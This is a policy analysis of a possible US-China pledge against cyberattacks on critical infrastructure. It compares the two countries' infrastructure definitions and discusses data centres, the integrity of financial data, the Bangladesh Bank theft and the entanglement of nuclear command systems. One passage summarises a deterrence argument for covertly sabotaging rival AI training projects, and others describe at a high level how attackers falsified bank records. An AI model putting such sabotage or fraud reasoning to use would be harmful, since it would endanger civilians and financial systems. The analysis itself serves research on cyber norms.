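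He was less impressed by the contents. Nobody had defined an information weapon. Since people can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, a ban on spreading "related technologies" might cover ordinary computers. A government could also call hosting an opposition group's website a hostile act. The sponsors affirmed each state's right and duty to protect its own critical information infrastructure, but only the general promise about hostile acts put other states' infrastructure off limits.

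Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had joined the sponsors by the time of the revised code, the United Nations' *信息安全国际行为准则* (2015). The six governments dropped the ban on information weapons and promised only not to carry out activities that conflict with international peace and security. They also promised not to use networks to interfere in other countries' internal affairs or damage their political, economic and social stability. A long blackout would presumably damage a country's stability, but in Beijing's view, a newspaper that criticizes the government might too. The infrastructure clause still covered only the protection of a state's own infrastructure.

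Western critics thought the sponsors had borrowed UN language selectively. Grigsby (2015) pointed out in *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction* that the sponsors left out the UN experts' statement that existing international law applies in cyberspace, while citing the same experts' view that states could develop more norms over time. McKune made a similar complaint about human rights, since the sponsors quoted the permitted restrictions on free expression at length but did not mention privacy.

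In June 2015 the United Nations experts only "noted" the code, in the same report that contained the norm against damaging infrastructure. The United States had proposed that norm, which was more specific than the code, and China accepted it that year. But according to McKune, Chinese officials often cited the code when other countries accused them of hacking, as though it proved their good faith.

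### The Global Data Security Initiative

In September 2020 Foreign Minister Wang Yi launched the Global Data Security Initiative. How much its clause on other countries' infrastructure covers depends on the translation. In New America's *Translation* of Wang's announcement, states should oppose using information technology to damage other countries' critical infrastructure. In the official English text, *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states should instead "stand against" activities that "impair or steal important data of other States' critical infrastructure".

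Wang's version would clearly cover a blackout. The official English could be read as protecting only data. Under that reading, an intruder who used a stolen password to open circuit breakers but left the company's files alone might not violate it. In both versions, states only declare what they oppose. The 2015 Obama–Xi pledge was firmer because each government said what it would not do or knowingly support.

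The initiative also condemns the theft of important data and mass surveillance of other countries. Salt Typhoon's collection of American phone records would be hard to reconcile with either position, though Beijing may have been thinking mainly of the NSA. Beijing promoted the initiative widely, and in March 2021 the Arab League became the first regional organisation to agree to develop it with China, according to DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Because Beijing wrote the text, American negotiators could reasonably ask to start from Wang's wording and replace "oppose" with "will not".

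### "Militarising" cyberspace

In October 2021 the Chinese government told the UN that states should handle the laws of war in cyberspace "with prudence" and avoid turning cyberspace into "a new battlefield". It wanted new legal instruments written for digital technology instead. China appears to worry that rules for fighting a cyberwar would make such a war seem normal, which would benefit the countries best equipped for it.

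The United States had given Beijing some reason to worry. Meyer reports that US Cyber Command's budget rose from $114 million in 2010 to $447 million in 2014, and that the Pentagon planned a force of 133 teams. A secret 2012 directive leaked by Snowden allowed cyber operations that could cause loss of life, apparently with the president's approval. But China was organising for this kind of war too, through the new branch that Xi created for its military hackers. A 2022 opinion piece in the state-run *China Daily* argued that the militarisation of network technology was already a fact and that other countries should accept "preventive self-defense" in cyberspace. The piece was not official policy and is hard to reconcile with it, because a government could use preventive self-defence to justify attacking a rival's grid first.

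The Western reply is that avoiding the subject leaves civilians less protected, because armies will hack each other in a war whether or not diplomats have discussed it, and the laws of war would restrain them. In 2014 the State Department suggested shielding critical civilian infrastructure from cyberattack, much as humanitarian law already protects some civilian sites, according to Meyer.

The Western side has the better argument about wartime, because China's promised new instruments do not exist and a commander needs some rule in the meantime. But the two sides are closer than they sound in speeches, because "prudence" stops short of refusal and a Chinese expert accepted the 2021 UN report that named humanitarian law. The dispute also matters less to a peacetime pledge, because the two governments could make one without agreeing on what would be lawful in a war.

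### China's official position on AI attacks

In July 2026, China gave the UN a new position paper from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* warned that "the taboo on cyber warfare has been openly broken" and that AI was making attacks easier and exposing critical infrastructure to high risk.

The remedies in Xinhua's summary of the paper, *中国发布《中国关于数智时代全球网络治理的立场文件》* (2026), are more general: states should follow the UN Charter, write new international rules on the risks of AI, and respect "digital sovereignty". Digital sovereignty extends cyber sovereignty to include a right to choose one's own AI technology without pressure to take sides, which is at least partly a complaint about American trade policy. Xinhua mentions no specific ban on attacking infrastructure.

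Beijing also insists that such rules should come from the UN. The paper rejects "small-circle governance", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026). China's cyber coordinator put multilateralism first among the lessons of nearly 30 years of UN talks (Wang 2026, *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei*). Beijing has made exceptions to this position, which would otherwise rule out a pledge with Washington. It signed the 2015 pledge, agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, and accepted the AI incident channel.

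Beijing's goals for the new AI dialogue with Washington are less clear. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Beijing had not published an agenda for the talks by early September, which left the Americans to supply many of the proposals.

### What Chinese scholars have proposed

Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, comes closest to describing a pledge. She suggests that the two governments identify categories of infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. But she puts these ideas under the heading of misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups, and does not say whether the lists would bind the Ministry of State Security or the NSA. The omission may be tactful, since the governments could agree on a list aimed at criminals and apply it to themselves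 later, but it could also leave state hackers out permanently.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai set three conditions for cooperation in May 2026, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The first is reciprocity, meaning both sides would share incident reports and testing methods, and China would not be "folded passively" into rules that Washington had written alone. The second is a scope limited to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, the protection of critical infrastructure and AI in nuclear command, so that security does not become an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. The third is openness to developing countries.

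A pledge on infrastructure could meet the first two conditions fairly easily, because it would bind both sides equally and would not restrict ordinary AI research. Vish's red line would not be reciprocal, because it would restrict only China. Any bilateral deal would have more difficulty meeting the openness condition, though the two countries could invite others to join later. Some Chinese experts seem less concerned about openness. Writers at CICIR, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, argued the same month that only China and the United States have the means to lead the world towards an effective system of AI governance.

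Other Chinese objections are about trust. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between experts and former officials), reports a fear that joint testing of AI models would let Americans spy on Chinese companies. Beijing would probably not accept inspection of a model's inner workings. Many Chinese observers also doubt that an American promise would outlast the president who made it.

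None of this is government policy. Beijing may let scholars float ideas it has not decided to adopt, and it can easily disown them. Levite and Lyu's 2019 article, first published in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Military Science, suggested that both countries refrain from attacking each other's nuclear command systems and from striking first with cyberweapons in a crisis. Its publication there shows that Chinese military readers could discuss restraint openly, but Beijing has not publicly adopted either suggestion.

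### Why would Beijing want a limit?

Beijing may fear American models it cannot obtain. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials at first treated the Mythos model as hype, or as a pretext for restricting China's access. They then began to worry that American firms could build powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, leaving its telecoms, infrastructure and logistics exposed. The two presidents revived official AI talks in May 2026, after a two-year gap and soon after Anthropic released Mythos to a few partners. This is consistent with Lee's account, but Mythos had alarmed Washington too, so the timing doesn't show whose fear mattered more.

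Beijing may also want to constrain a stronger rival, with or without AI. According to Levite and Lyu, China believes that the United States has the best offensive tools and suspects it of seeking dominance in cyberspace. They say China worries that American hackers would strike first in a crisis, to stop it from obstructing US forces on their way to East Asia. This would explain why Beijing proposed banning information weapons in 2011, long before Mythos existed. The motive fits less well with an infrastructure pledge, which could require China to give up the access to American utilities that its hackers have apparently spent years acquiring. A government that mainly wanted to restrain its rival might prefer a vague code that it could quote against Washington, which is mostly what Beijing has offered. But diplomats also write vague texts when many countries have to agree.

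Beijing's wish to constrain the United States better explains its long interest in rules, but fear of the models may also explain some of its urgency in 2026. The evidence for that fear comes mostly from one analyst's account.

Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggested in the DigiChina forum that Washington consider letting China share in the defensive uses of such models. Beijing's response to such an offer could show which concern matters more to it. If it mainly fears the models, it should value the offer highly and might settle for it. If it mainly wants to restrain American hackers, it would take the help and keep asking for limits on the NSA and Cyber Command.

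In May, Anthropic's chief executive estimated that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind Mythos. If Beijing loses interest in limits once its companies catch up, its interest probably came mainly from fear of the models. If it stays interested, the broader rivalry is the more likely explanation, although fear could also persist because Chinese power companies will still have flaws to fix even when Chinese models can find them.

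The most useful evidence would be a Chinese draft of a pledge. A draft that required both countries to give up their access to each other's utilities would suggest that Beijing cares more about protecting its own infrastructure than about being able to attack America's. A draft that banned advanced AI hacking tools but left existing access alone would restrict the United States where it is strongest and restrict China much less.

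## Which systems would a pledge protect?

American and Chinese rules both treat power, water, transport, finance and telecommunications as critical. They differ on many of the other sectors, and neither government publishes a list of the specific plants and networks it considers critical. A pledge would therefore need its own definition. For peacetime, the most workable definition would probably cover any company that supplies civilians in a few named sectors, even if it also supplies a military base.

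### The American definition

In 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, the US Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition names no industries, and presidents have set out the sectors by directive. The current list is in National Security Memorandum 22, which Joe Biden issued in April 2024. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the memorandum kept the existing 16 sectors and put a federal agency in charge of each.

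In March 2025 Trump ordered a review of the memorandum, according to the Federal Register. A year later, the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) found that the review had produced no new policy. In August, Johnson (2026) still counted 16 sectors in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

The sectors are much broader than the legal definition of critical infrastructure. Hotels belong to the commercial facilities sector, but the loss of one hotel would not debilitate the country. The federal government has therefore also tried to list individual sites, but its first attempt went poorly. According to the Congressional Research Service, a national database grew from 160 sites in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one site, while New York entered subway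 stations separately. Congress then required a shorter, classified list, which had 1,404 entries by May 2021, 88 of them in the top category. However, some states had declined to contribute, and CISA told government auditors that the list was of little use.

Biden's memorandum ordered another list, of organisations whose failure would do damage across the country. This list is not public either, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure*. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has since said the agency is moving from broad sectors towards the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm (GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*).

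### The Chinese definition

China's Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect in January 2026, requires the state to protect critical information infrastructure from "attacks, intrusions, interference and damage", as translated in the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025). Regulations from 2021, translated by Stanford's DigiChina project as *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations* (2021), cover important networks and information systems in eight named sectors if their destruction, failure or a data leak could gravely harm national security, the economy or the public interest. The original Chinese text also includes "other" systems that could cause such harm, so the regulations are not limited to the eight sectors.

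In China, each sector's regulator decides which systems qualify. It writes the criteria, files them with the Ministry of Public Security, applies them, and tells the ministry and the system's operator the result. It must consider how important the system is to the sector's core work, how much harm its failure or a leak would do, and how other sectors would suffer. The regulations don't require anyone to publish the results, and Beijing has not released a list. A Chinese power company should therefore know whether its control network qualifies, but American negotiators would not.

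The amendments, adopted in October 2025, made the category slightly less important for punishing foreigners. The law used to hold people overseas responsible if they harmed critical information infrastructure with grave consequences. Zhang (2026) explains in *China*, a note for the Law Library of Congress, that the law now applies to any overseas activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, although sanctions still require grave consequences.

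In China, a system can qualify as critical because a leak of its data would be harmful, even if nobody would notice it going offline. The American definition refers only to incapacity or destruction. If the two governments negotiated a promise not to "harm" each other's critical systems and used the Chinese definition, Beijing could argue that stealing a sensitive database broke the promise. A promise that banned only disruption would avoid this dispute.

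The other difference is that China's law applies only in mainland China, which excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, according to a translator's note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*. A pledge that borrowed the Chinese category could therefore omit Hong Kong's banks, while one that covered all "Chinese territory" could start an argument about Taiwan before any discussion of infrastructure.

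### Where the two lists overlap

| United States | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Energy; nuclear reactors, materials and waste | Energy | Overlap, though China does not list nuclear power separately |
| Water and wastewater; dams | Water | Partial overlap: the Chinese term usually means rivers, dams and irrigation, so city tap water might come under public services |
| Transportation systems | Transport | Close overlap |
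| Financial services | Finance | Close overlap |
| Communications; information technology | Public telecommunications and information services | Overlap, with unclear edges around data centres |
| Government services and facilities | E-government | The American sector is broader and includes buildings |
| Defence industrial base | Defence science, technology and industry | Overlap, but in systems each military has reason to attack |
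| Healthcare and public health; emergency services | Public services | Probable overlap, though China names neither |
| Chemicals; critical manufacturing; commercial facilities; food and agriculture | None named | Gap, unless a regulator uses the "other" category |
| None | Other systems whose failure or leaked data could cause grave harm | China's list is open-ended |

The American list is broader on paper and easier for outsiders to use because the sector names and descriptions are published. The Chinese list is shorter but more flexible, since a regulator can add a system without telling anyone abroad. If each side promised to respect whatever the other considered critical, the United States would be making a promise about systems it could not identify. China would have a similar problem with the classified American lists, although it would know the names of the sectors.

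Both countries also count their weapons makers as critical infrastructure. A pledge that covered everything on either country's list would protect missile factories as well as waterworks, and neither military is likely to accept that.

### A power company that also supplies a naval base

The two governments could define what a pledge protects by sector, by named facility or by effect on civilians. The choice matters for companies like Guam's public power company, which supplies both the island's residents and the US Navy.

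If the pledge covered the energy sector, it would protect the whole company, including the lines to the base. Hackers would not need to work out which customers a substation serves, and neither side would have to reveal anything about its grid. But each military would give up a target it might want. The same problem would arise well beyond electricity, because the American armed forces rely on outside companies for energy, water, communications and transport, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Support to National Security Memorandum 22*. A long list of sectors would also make violations more common. If hacking a shopping centre broke the same promise as blacking out a city, a president would soon stop treating every violation as serious.

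Naming facilities would make the pledge more precise. The United States could list the substations that serve the city and leave out the one that serves the base. India and Pakistan, two hostile nuclear powers, already do this for nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack the sites. But a country has few nuclear installations, and their locations are usually known. A power grid has thousands of substations, and listing the ones that matter most would give the other side a guide to targets if the pledge ever failed. Leaving out the naval base's substation would also suggest to Beijing that it has military value, and might look like permission to attack it.

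A short list would have missed many places that Chinese hackers have entered. The Littleton utility, for example, supplies two small towns and would be unlikely to appear on a list of the top 88 sites, or even the top 1,404. A list that included every small utility would be much longer and go out of date quickly.

Under an effects test, the pledge would forbid any operation that cut off electricity to civilians, in Littleton as much as in New York, whatever system the hackers used. The hackers could still cut the base's own supply if the city kept its power. Of the three, this test best fits the purpose of a pledge. It resembles CISA's list of 55 "national critical functions", such as distributing electricity, which the agency uses in addition to the sectors.

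However, hackers can't always predict the effect of an attack. Switching off one substation may overload another and black out the city anyway, and an AI agent choosing its own route through the network could make the same mistake faster. To be confident of hitting only the base, hackers would have to study the company's network for a long time, so the test might encourage the pre-positioning that worries Washington. The test also wouldn't cover hackers who waited inside the network, since civilians would feel no effect until the attack.

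In peacetime, combining tests would work better than relying on any one. The pledge could name perhaps five sectors, such as power, water, health care, transport and telecommunications, and forbid disrupting any system in them that civilians depend on, even if the company running it also serves the military. An exception for those companies would be of little use, because neither country has a good reason to cut off the other's naval bases in peacetime, and it would invite excuses for disrupting civilian systems. Whether a substation supplies a base matters much more in a war, when that could make it a lawful target.

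Beijing would still be giving up something valuable. If Volt Typhoon is meant to slow an American military response, companies that supply bases are probably among those China most wants to be able to disrupt. Exempting these companies would make a pledge easier for China to sign, but it would leave people who use the same power company as the Navy unprotected.

### The list Biden gave Putin

At a summit in Geneva on June 16, 2021, President Joe Biden told Vladimir Putin that certain infrastructure should be off limits to attack, by cyber or any other means. A ransomware gang based in Russia had recently forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. Biden told reporters that he had given Putin a list of 16 "entities" that counted as critical under US policy, from energy to water. The White House did not publish the list, but his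 description matches the 16 official US critical infrastructure sectors.

Putin did not promise to respect it. The two presidents agreed only that experts would work on what should be off limits, and the experts never announced an understanding. The attacks soon resumed. In early July, the gang REvil attacked customers of Kaseya, an American software company, and affected up to 1,500 businesses. In September, another Russian-speaking gang, BlackMatter, hit a grain cooperative in Iowa. BlackMatter had said that it would spare critical infrastructure, but when the cooperative objected that it was part of the food supply, the gang replied that the cooperative didn't qualify. Food and agriculture is one of the 16 sectors, but a gang that wants a ransom can easily define critical infrastructure more narrowly.

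Washington did get some cooperation. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested 14 suspected members of REvil and said it had acted at the request of the United States. The arrests probably had more to do with Biden's continued pressure and Russia's wish for leverage during the talks over Ukraine than with the list. The cooperation ended after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

As the invasion began, Russian state hackers disabled satellite modems on a network belonging to Viasat, an American company. Communications is one of the 16 sectors, but the modems were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and nobody had said publicly whether the list covered American companies' equipment abroad. In January 2024, hackers made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, a small town in Texas, though residents still had water. A Russian group claimed responsibility, and American prosecutors later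 alleged that Russian military intelligence had founded and directed it. If that is true, the attack was a fairly clear breach of what Biden had asked for.

This record is evidence against relying on a list alone, but weaker evidence against a mutual pledge, because Russia had accepted no obligation and the United States had offered no restraint in return. The list's breadth probably didn't help, since it covered so much of the economy that criminals were bound to attack something on it within weeks. A pledge with China should also state which facilities abroad it covers, a question Biden apparently left open.

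### Would AI data centres count?

Data centres don't fit neatly into either country's categories. Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral who testified to Congress in April, places them partly in the communications sector and partly in information technology. Johnson reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants a separate AI sector made up of models, chips and data centres. Andersen, at CISA, thinks data centres are probably critical but sees AI itself as only something they produce. China's amended law provides for state support for computing power but doesn't declare it critical, so a Chinese data centre would count as critical infrastructure only if a regulator designated it.

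Many data centres would pass the effects test. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Iran said it was trying to identify their role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. According to Montgomery, one strike caused little disruption, but the other cut off millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi from transport, food delivery and financial services. A cyberattack could cause as much disruption as Amazon's accidental failure in October 2025, which he says affected banks, airlines and messaging apps and may have cost billions of dollars in less than a day.

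A data centre that only trains new AI models is different, because it could stop for a week without any civilian losing an essential service. Some strategists want to keep such data centres open to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country close to building a vastly superior AI would threaten its rivals, because it could use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it. The rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project first. If every government expected this, in the paper's argument, none would rush ahead. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The sabotage could start with covert interference in a model's training and escalate through cyberattacks to bombing data centres.

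A pledge that protected all data centres would forbid the cyberattacks in this plan. A government that kept the pledge could respond to a dangerous AI project only with diplomacy, sanctions or physical force. Bombing a data centre would be far more likely to start a war than corrupting its files, so people who find the deterrence argument convincing have a serious reason to exclude AI training centres from the pledge.

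But the argument has practical problems that an exemption would make worse. Hackers would need existing access to a project to stop it quickly, so both countries would have a reason to pre-position in each other's most valuable computers. Neither has said publicly what would make a project dangerous enough to sabotage, and each could call any leading project dangerous. Companies can also move the same chips from training a model to serving customers, so an attack meant to delay a future system might shut down one that hospitals already use. As with the naval base, an attacker who cut the data centre's electricity instead could black out its neighbours.

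The two countries would not benefit equally from protecting data centres either. As Johnson notes, the leading AI companies and most of their computing resources are in the United States. Full protection would therefore favour the United States, and China might ask for something in return, such as looser controls on chips.

A first pledge should probably protect data centres only where civilians depend on the services they run, and not mention AI training. It would forbid shutting down a cloud provider that banks and hospitals use, but would neither approve nor ban the sabotage of a training project. This ambiguity is uncomfortable, but to avoid it the two governments would have to agree on which AI projects are too dangerous to allow before they could protect water supplies, and they have barely begun to discuss that.

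## Do financial records and nuclear command systems need pledges of their own?

A pledge limited to power, water, health care, transport and telecommunications would leave out banks, and a test based on harm to civilians would leave out most of the networks that control nuclear weapons. Experts have proposed a separate pledge for each. A pledge on financial records would be fairly easy to define and would require either government to give up little, but it would not stop the attackers most likely to rob a bank. A pledge on nuclear command systems matters more, because a misread intrusion could help start a nuclear war. But neither country wants to say exactly what those systems include, and American and Chinese experts disagree about whether to ban intrusions into them.

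### The Carnegie proposal on financial data

*Towards a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (Maurer, Levite and Perkovich, 2017) drafts a rule for the leaders of the G20. Under the rule, a state must not "conduct or knowingly support" an activity that "intentionally manipulates the integrity" of the data and algorithms that banks and similar firms store or send. The rule would cover all financial institutions, in war and in peace.

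The phrase "conduct or knowingly support" also appears in the 2015 UN norm on infrastructure and in the Obama–Xi pledge. But the Carnegie wording leaves out the UN norm's condition that the activity must also violate international law. The law on financial data is unsettled. Lawyers disagree about whether falsifying a bank's records could count as a use of force, and the first Tallinn Manual (2013) did not treat data as an "object" protected by the laws of war. Under the Carnegie wording, a government could not excuse falsifying financial records by arguing that no law forbids it.

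The proposal singles out integrity because false records are harder to recover from than stolen or unavailable ones. If someone alters a bank's records, the bank must first find out which are false, and by then it may have made payments it can't legally reverse.

This choice also allows espionage, since a spy could read a bank's records without breaking the rule. But a hacker who shut down card payments across a country without changing anyone's balance would not break it either. In their shorter brief, *Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (2017), Maurer, Levite and Perkovich suggest that the G20 commission a report on whether the rule should cover availability as well. Until it did, governments would need a separate promise against disrupting payments.

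The second part of the proposal would require a state to respond promptly to "appropriate requests" to help stop the manipulation of financial data if the activity came from its territory, passed through it, or was the work of its citizens. The third part is an expectation that banks will follow existing security standards, so that they don't neglect their own defences because governments have promised restraint.

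The duty to assist would only partly solve the problem of attribution. Maurer and colleagues argue that it avoids the problem because the victim no longer has to prove who was responsible before asking for help. But a government could answer that it had found nothing, as it can under the similar UN norm, and it would not have to give help that its own law does not permit. The duty would still be useful, because repeated refusals would give other countries a reason to be suspicious.

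### What the G20 said

Nine days before the proposal appeared, the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, including those of the United States and China, warned in one paragraph of their *Communiqué* (2017) that the malicious use of digital technology could disrupt financial services, undermine confidence and endanger financial stability. They promised to make their financial institutions more resilient and asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to review existing rules and report by October.

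The ministers did not promise that their own governments would refrain from anything, whereas the Carnegie proposal would have limited those governments' own hacking. They described a threat to the G20's banks "including from countries outside the G20", although several G20 members have some of the world's most capable state hackers. They also did not define malicious use or distinguish altered records from interrupted services.

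The G20 leaders had a chance to adopt it in July. Instead, they repeated the ministers' warning and said they would look to the Board's review for guidance, according to iTnews' *G20 leaders fret over 'malicious' bank attacks*. The communiqué is therefore good evidence that Washington and Beijing both worry about attacks on banks, but not that either has accepted a limit.

### How one false entry could spread

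Suppose an intruder controls a company, adds $200 million to its account at one bank, and adjusts the bank's internal totals so that the books still balance. The company uses the money to buy goods from a supplier that has its account at a second bank. Both banks have accounts at the central bank, which settles the payment by moving $200 million from the first bank's account to the second's. The second bank credits the supplier, which pays wages and debts through several other banks.

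By evening, one false entry has led to a series of genuine payments among people who have done nothing wrong. The central bank's ledger is accurate, because the first bank did order the payment. When the first bank discovers the fraud, it probably can't recover the money from the second, because of settlement finality, the legal principle that a completed payment stands. Restoring the previous night's backup would erase honest customers' transactions at the first bank and change nothing at the others. If the loss were large enough, the first bank might miss its own payments, and the banks waiting for that money could run short too.

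Banks compare their records with those of the central bank and other banks, so a missing $200 million would probably come to light quickly. Slow corruption of those records is more worrying. A 2017 MIT study, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Protecting Financial Stability*, found that participants feared a gradual attack more than an immediate shutdown, which large banks prepare for. Small changes to many accounts would be hard to notice, and the bank would copy them into its backups. After several months, it might have no recent records it could trust.

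An AI agent might make it easier to falsify financial records, because the attacker has to keep thousands of small false entries consistent with one another for a long time. Banks could use similar models to look for inconsistencies, so it isn't clear which side would gain more.

The damage could also cross borders. If false records bankrupted a large bank, its foreign creditors would lose money too, and they might stop lending to similar banks whose records were sound. Maurer and colleagues contrast this cross-border spread with an attack on a power grid, which mostly hurts one country and perhaps its neighbours.

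### What the Bangladesh Bank thieves corrupted

In February 2016, hackers whom the US government has linked to North Korea tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. According to an FBI affidavit published by the Justice Department, they began looking at banks in Bangladesh in October 2014. They posed as a job applicant in emails to employees, and the résumé link in those emails may have led to the malware that first got them into the bank's network. They then moved through the network to the computers the bank used for SWIFT, the system banks use to send one another payment instructions.

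From there the hackers could impersonate authorised staff. They instructed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept a dollar account, to pay people in the Philippines and Sri Lanka. The Philippine accounts had been open under false names since May 2015. To delay discovery, the hackers used malware that interfered with the bank's database of sent messages and with the confirmations it normally printed or saved, then deleted traces of the interference.

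The New York Fed blocked 30 of the transfers but let five through, according to Dark Reading's *Bangladesh Bank Theft*. A bank in Sri Lanka stopped a $20 million payment. The remaining $81 million went to the Philippines, where the thieves laundered it partly through casinos.

The hackers corrupted Bangladesh Bank's records of its own messages but, as far as anyone knows, did not alter the ledger in New York. The New York Fed's *Statement on Media Reports About Bangladesh* (2016) said that the Fed had no evidence of a break-in and that SWIFT had fully authenticated the instructions. The Fed's record of what it had paid, and to whom, was correct, but it had followed valid instructions from someone with no right to give them. In a letter quoted by The Daily Star, the Fed explained that its further checks protected it from sending dollars to people or places under sanctions, and did not protect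 its customers from unauthorised transfers.

The theft is therefore an imperfect example of the danger that the Carnegie researchers had in mind. They cited it to show the scale of the threat, but it left the world's main ledgers intact and did not cause a financial crisis. It also exposes a possible gap in their wording. The hackers plainly manipulated data when they altered the message database, but the forged instructions did the real damage, and those reached New York exactly as the hackers had written them. A lawyer could argue about whether anyone had manipulated the "integrity" of those instructions. A pledge should explicitly cover forged payment instructions as well as altered records.

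A promise between Washington and Beijing would not have bound the thieves, because North Korea would not have been a party to it. The duty to assist could help more in such cases if hackers worked through Chinese or American networks, but it is about stopping an attack and does not mention returning the money. The Daily Observer reported that about $66.4 million was still missing in August 2026. Bangladeshi police had only recently finished a draft charge sheet naming 64 people and institutions (The Financial Express' *CID submits draft chargesheet naming 64 individuals, entities* (2026)).

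### Does interdependence make the promise easy to keep?

The Carnegie researchers think large economies already avoid falsifying financial data because the resulting panic would hurt them too. The United States reportedly considered a cyberattack on Iraq's banks in 2003 and rejected it for fear of setting a precedent. Maurer and colleagues add that American officials also held back from such attacks in exercises simulating a conflict with China. They cite China's successful campaign to have its currency included in the International Monetary Fund's reserve basket as evidence of its stake in the financial system.

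This is moderate evidence of American restraint and weaker evidence of Chinese restraint. A government that wants international status for its currency has a reason to protect confidence in banks generally, but it might still attack a particular bank during a war. The public also can't know about manipulation that nobody has detected.

Sanctions complicate the argument. A government that freezes a bank's assets or bars it from dollar payments hasn't falsified any records, so the Carnegie rule would allow this. The United States would keep its main financial weapon, while China would have fewer such weapons because its currency is less widely used. Beijing might reasonably ask why altering a balance is forbidden when making the same money unusable is allowed. The best answer is that everyone can see a sanction and a government can, in principle, lift it, whereas false entries spread doubt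 even about records that nobody has touched. But sanctions also reduce the incentive to keep the pledge. After the United States and its allies froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, Russia had less to lose from a crisis in Western finance. Sanctions can make a country more detached from the global economy, and Maurer and colleagues did not expect relatively detached countries to comply.

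Separate payment systems could have a similar effect. China has operated its own system for cross-border payments in renminbi since 2015. As more trade moves to such systems, false records at an American bank would do less direct harm to Chinese companies. The indirect harm would still be large, because China sells goods to countries that pay in dollars and holds a lot of American government debt. An American banking panic would worry China unless it came to depend much less on the dollar.

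The third complication is that intelligence agencies want to know who is paying whom, partly to find terrorists and people evading sanctions. The QTFY hackers' victims included the Federal Reserve. The rule permits spies to read financial records, but they usually have to install software or delete login records to do it, so a literal interpretation would outlaw much ordinary espionage. The pledge could avoid this by protecting only balances, ownership records, prices, payment instructions and the programs that process them. Even then, a spy who could read these might also be able to change them, so the victim would have to trust the other government not to.

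Because the two countries' finances are interdependent, they give up little by making this promise in peacetime. Interdependence cannot guarantee the promise in a war, however, if both countries have already cut most of their financial ties. The researchers still want the promise to apply in wartime, because the damage could spread back to the attacker and because countries need money to rebuild afterwards. They suggest that the United States could keep its doctrine of attacking economic targets that sustain a war, which would allow it to bomb a bank's building, but give up the right to falsify the bank's accounts. Bombing a bank that has an intact backup of its records elsewhere may do less harm to the rest of the world than falsifying those records.

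### Why nuclear command systems are harder to separate

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems are the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warning of attacks and control nuclear forces. A promise not to hack them would be separate from legal protections for nuclear power stations and from the understanding that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A president with full control of that decision could still make a terrible one if hackers had falsified the warning.

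*China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough joint study of the problem. The Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies spent four years on it. Both teams consulted current and former officials but used only public information, and neither government promised to accept their findings.

The main difficulty is that countries do not keep separate networks for nuclear war. Some of the satellites that warn of a missile attack or carry orders to nuclear forces also support ordinary military operations. In 2021 the Pentagon was planning a system to link sensors and communications across all its services, which officials said would be "intertwined" with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). China may already have been using one command system for both its nuclear and conventional missiles, and its long-range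 radars may also serve both purposes. The report's definition of NC3 includes power supplies, so some of the supporting systems are civilian.

Analysts call this overlap entanglement. James Acton, a physicist at Carnegie, explained the danger in a 2018 article, *Escalation through Entanglement*. American early-warning satellites can detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, which helps missile defences shoot them down. In a conventional war, China might therefore attack the satellites only to get its conventional missiles through. American leaders would also lose part of their warning of a nuclear attack, and might conclude that one was coming.

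Hacking adds a further problem, which can arise before any attack has happened. Suppose Chinese technicians, during a crisis, find American spyware in a network that connects commanders to missile units. The Americans may have put it there only to check that China was not preparing a launch, but the same access could let them block an order to launch. As one experienced operator put it, "when you are in, you are in". The technicians can't tell their leaders what the Americans intended, or whether there is more spyware they haven't found.

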